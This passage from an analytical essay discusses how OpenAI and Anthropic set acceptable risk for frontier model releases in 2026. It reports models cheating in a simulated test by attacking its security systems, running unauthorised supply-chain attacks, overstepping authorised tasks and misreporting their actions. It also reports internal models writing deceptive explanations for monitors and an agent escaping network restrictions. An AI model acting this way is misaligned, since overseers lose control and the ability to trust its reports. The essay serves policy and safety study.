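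Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem" and didn't take the infinity literally. An analyst can remove it by capping the loss, for instance at some value for the survival of humanity. But the answer then depends heavily on the cap and the shape of the tail, the two things the analyst knows least about.

William Nordhaus of Yale replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people are strongly averse to risk, and society cannot learn about the danger and respond in time. He also objected that assuming unlimited harm would oblige society to spend nearly everything on preventing any tiny chance of extinction, such as an asteroid impact, which no society does.

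If Weitzman is right, a limit on expected damage is a poor way to judge the worst AI risks, because two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions by assuming different maximum losses. A provider would do better to limit the probability of any disaster above a stated size, and to admit that it can't calculate the safety margin from data.

Nordhaus's reply suggests that a limit on expected damage can work if the provider states the largest loss it counts and can still correct a mistake. The reply is weakest for the AI risks that worry people most, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, and people who have lost control of a model can no longer correct the mistake.

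### Four decisions of August and September 2026

| Decision | What the company accepted | Criterion | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August: GPT-6 Astra may be Critical for hacking | Further development under stricter controls | OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level | A cautious assumption, without a figure |
| OpenAI, 1 September: Astra is Critical | Release, with advanced hacking abilities for selected testers only | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No figure |
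| Anthropic, 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5 | Release | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached, misalignment risk "low" | The ratings don't reveal one |
| OpenAI, 28 September: GPT-6.1 Astra | No release | Staying within authorised limits and reporting honestly | The required standard is unpublished |

### GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI hadn't established that Astra could do either. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level because of preliminary tests and expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and it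 monitored every agent that ran on the model. In effect, OpenAI put the burden of proof on itself, which is sensible because tests can only establish a minimum level of capability.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced a wider pause, Anthropic insisted it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency of the company's measures to the Hugging Face attack, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research. Both companies may have been right, since their models differed, but outsiders couldn't tell without a common criterion for acceptable risk.

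By 1 September, OpenAI had firmer evidence. Astra had built a series of exploits that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model two days later because it believed the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI didn't put a probability on that harm, so there is no stated limit from which to measure a margin. The version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed also lacked detailed security measures for the Critical level. OpenAI therefore seems to have worked out many of the level's requirements in the same weeks that it judged whether Astra met them.

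The most useful published figure is for attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a tenfold allowance for error, the company in the hospital example needed a measured leak rate of at most 1.7 percent, so other safeguards would have to stop four in five of the 8.5 percent of requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI's filters and account checks may well do this, since its test requests were deliberately difficult, but *Path to Astra* gives no figure for refusals and the other safeguards combined.

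Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got GPT-6 Astra first and that paying customers would follow within days. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the early access was meant to let businesses fix their vulnerabilities. A few days may have helped them make a start, but OpenAI could have learned little from monitoring. The limits on advanced hacking features were a more substantial restriction than the staged release.

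OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none.

A test by AISI had the opposite result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent for Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Both results may be correct, because the situations differed. But a provider with only one of them would have concluded either that the problem had disappeared or that it had more than quadrupled,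 depending on which result it had. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. It therefore had to rely on safeguards to argue that the risk from known weapons was acceptable, but for novel weapons it could still argue that the model wasn't capable enough. Novel weapons could do the most damage, so the CB-2 finding needs the wider safety margin. However, finding that a model is below a threshold doesn't show how far below it is.

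The rating of misalignment risk as "low" is even harder to interpret. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated "very low". thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic as calling the risk from Opus 5 very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic uses these words consistently, the risk rose from "very low" in July to "low" in September, and the company still released the newer model. It may have had good reasons, but to judge the decision, an outsider would need to know what "low" means and which rating would stop a release.

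Comparison with an existing model had similar limits in the case of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. In May, Anthropic (2026) noted that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low given its safeguards. But Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos Preview, so the comparison was a weak reason to release Opus 4.8 more widely, and the argument depended mostly on the safeguards.

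### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and didn't always report accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

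Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that, in deciding on the delay, OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want a model that doesn't give up easily, but such a model may also carry on when it should stop and ask.

The stated reasons concern the model's tendencies, which the Code lets providers leave out of their tiers. OpenAI could have argued that its monitors would catch the misbehaviour, but it withheld the model instead. Of the four decisions, this one is the best evidence that a company's own standard can stop a commercial release. But OpenAI has not published the standard, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short of it, or by what margin GPT-6 Astra had met it.

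Shelving a release also leaves open how the company may use the model internally. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use the most advanced systems internally first, and cite researchers who think companies may largely lack rules for deciding on such use.

### Doubts about unreleased models in November

The question of internal use became more pressing on 24 November, when Mills (2026) reported on fears among staff at both companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. The sources also claimed that the most advanced internal models wrote deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors.

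Outsiders can't check these claims, although OpenAI's published findings on how well it can monitor Astra's reasoning make the last one more plausible. An Anthropic spokesperson correctly replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, so a company that can't justify releasing a model needs a separate justification for continuing to use it.

### Requiring proof of safety before release

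One response to these difficulties is to forbid release until the provider has proof that a model is safe. The case for this is strongest where the first accident could be irreversible. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe. Under his rule, nobody acts until there is evidence of danger, which might come too late. Requiring proof of safety would treat AI companies more like drug makers, which have to provide evidence of safety before they can sell a medicine.

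Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation on these risks. According to Mathur, it would require companies to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it, and would let regulators block any of these steps if they judged the risk unacceptable.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to produce the proof. Shah and colleagues think very powerful systems could plausibly exist by 2030 and doubt that methods with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. The rule could therefore amount to a ban of unknown length. It would also deny the models to people who would use them for defence. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei considers this typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. Requiring strong evidence about a short list of disasters would be more workable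 than requiring proof of safety in general.

### Releasing under layers of safeguards

Shah and colleagues favour layers of protection. Training should make the model behave well, and access controls and monitoring should limit the damage if it doesn't. OpenAI released Astra on roughly this basis. The best argument for the approach is that it uses tools companies already have and lets them correct mistakes. The approach depends on abilities improving without large sudden jumps, so that companies discover flaws in their safeguards before much more dangerous models exist.

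A sufficiently capable model might defeat several layers of safeguards at once. By concealing its intentions, it could pass alignment tests and mislead monitors. People also have to act on what the monitors detect. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. An agent trying to do serious harm could do a lot of damage in that time, so a safety case based on layered safeguards has to include how fast the company responds.

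### Weighing benefits and rivals' conduct

Other people accept more risk because withholding a model also means forgoing its benefits. Suppose a model would bring €50 billion of benefits a year, so that a six-week delay forgoes about €5.8 billion. If the delay is meant to avoid a disaster that would cost €10 trillion, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that disaster by at least 1 in 1,700. A company should then wait if it expects its extra safety work to lower the chance by 1 in 1,000, but release if it expects only 1 in 10,000.

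This reasoning is sound, but nobody can estimate the reduction to within a factor of ten. The benefits also include rare, extreme outcomes, such as a cure for many diseases at once, so the result can depend mainly on guesses about the best and worst cases.

Competition makes it harder to judge how much risk is acceptable. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. This argument weighs against pausing for years, but hardly against a six-week delay. Like any argument from marginal risk, it also sets no limit on the total risk from all companies.

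### Slowing development until measurement catches up

If the main problem is that abilities improve faster than anyone can measure them, slowing development addresses the cause. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wants companies to slow down enough to proceed safely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for common limits across the industry, and progress beyond them would depend on how well companies understand their models. His proposal appears in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), which is otherwise dismissive of such warnings.

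Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model would make little difference unless the company used the time to improve its tests and safeguards. If task horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30 percent in six weeks. The uncertainty in measuring them is larger, since the upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.5 times the estimate, or about six and a half months of growth. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Eadicicco reports that it will also wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on future ones.

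The main objection to slowing down is that nobody has defined when measurement will have caught up. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if Anthropic is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Outsiders can't check whether a company is satisfied. Researchers may also need access to more capable models to learn how to measure them, and competitors may continue meanwhile.

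A company could answer part of this objection by setting out in advance the conditions for resuming. It might require a hacking test on which its best model still fails a third of the tasks, and monitors that catch at least a stated share of sabotage. An evaluator inside the company could then check whether these conditions had been met before training began.
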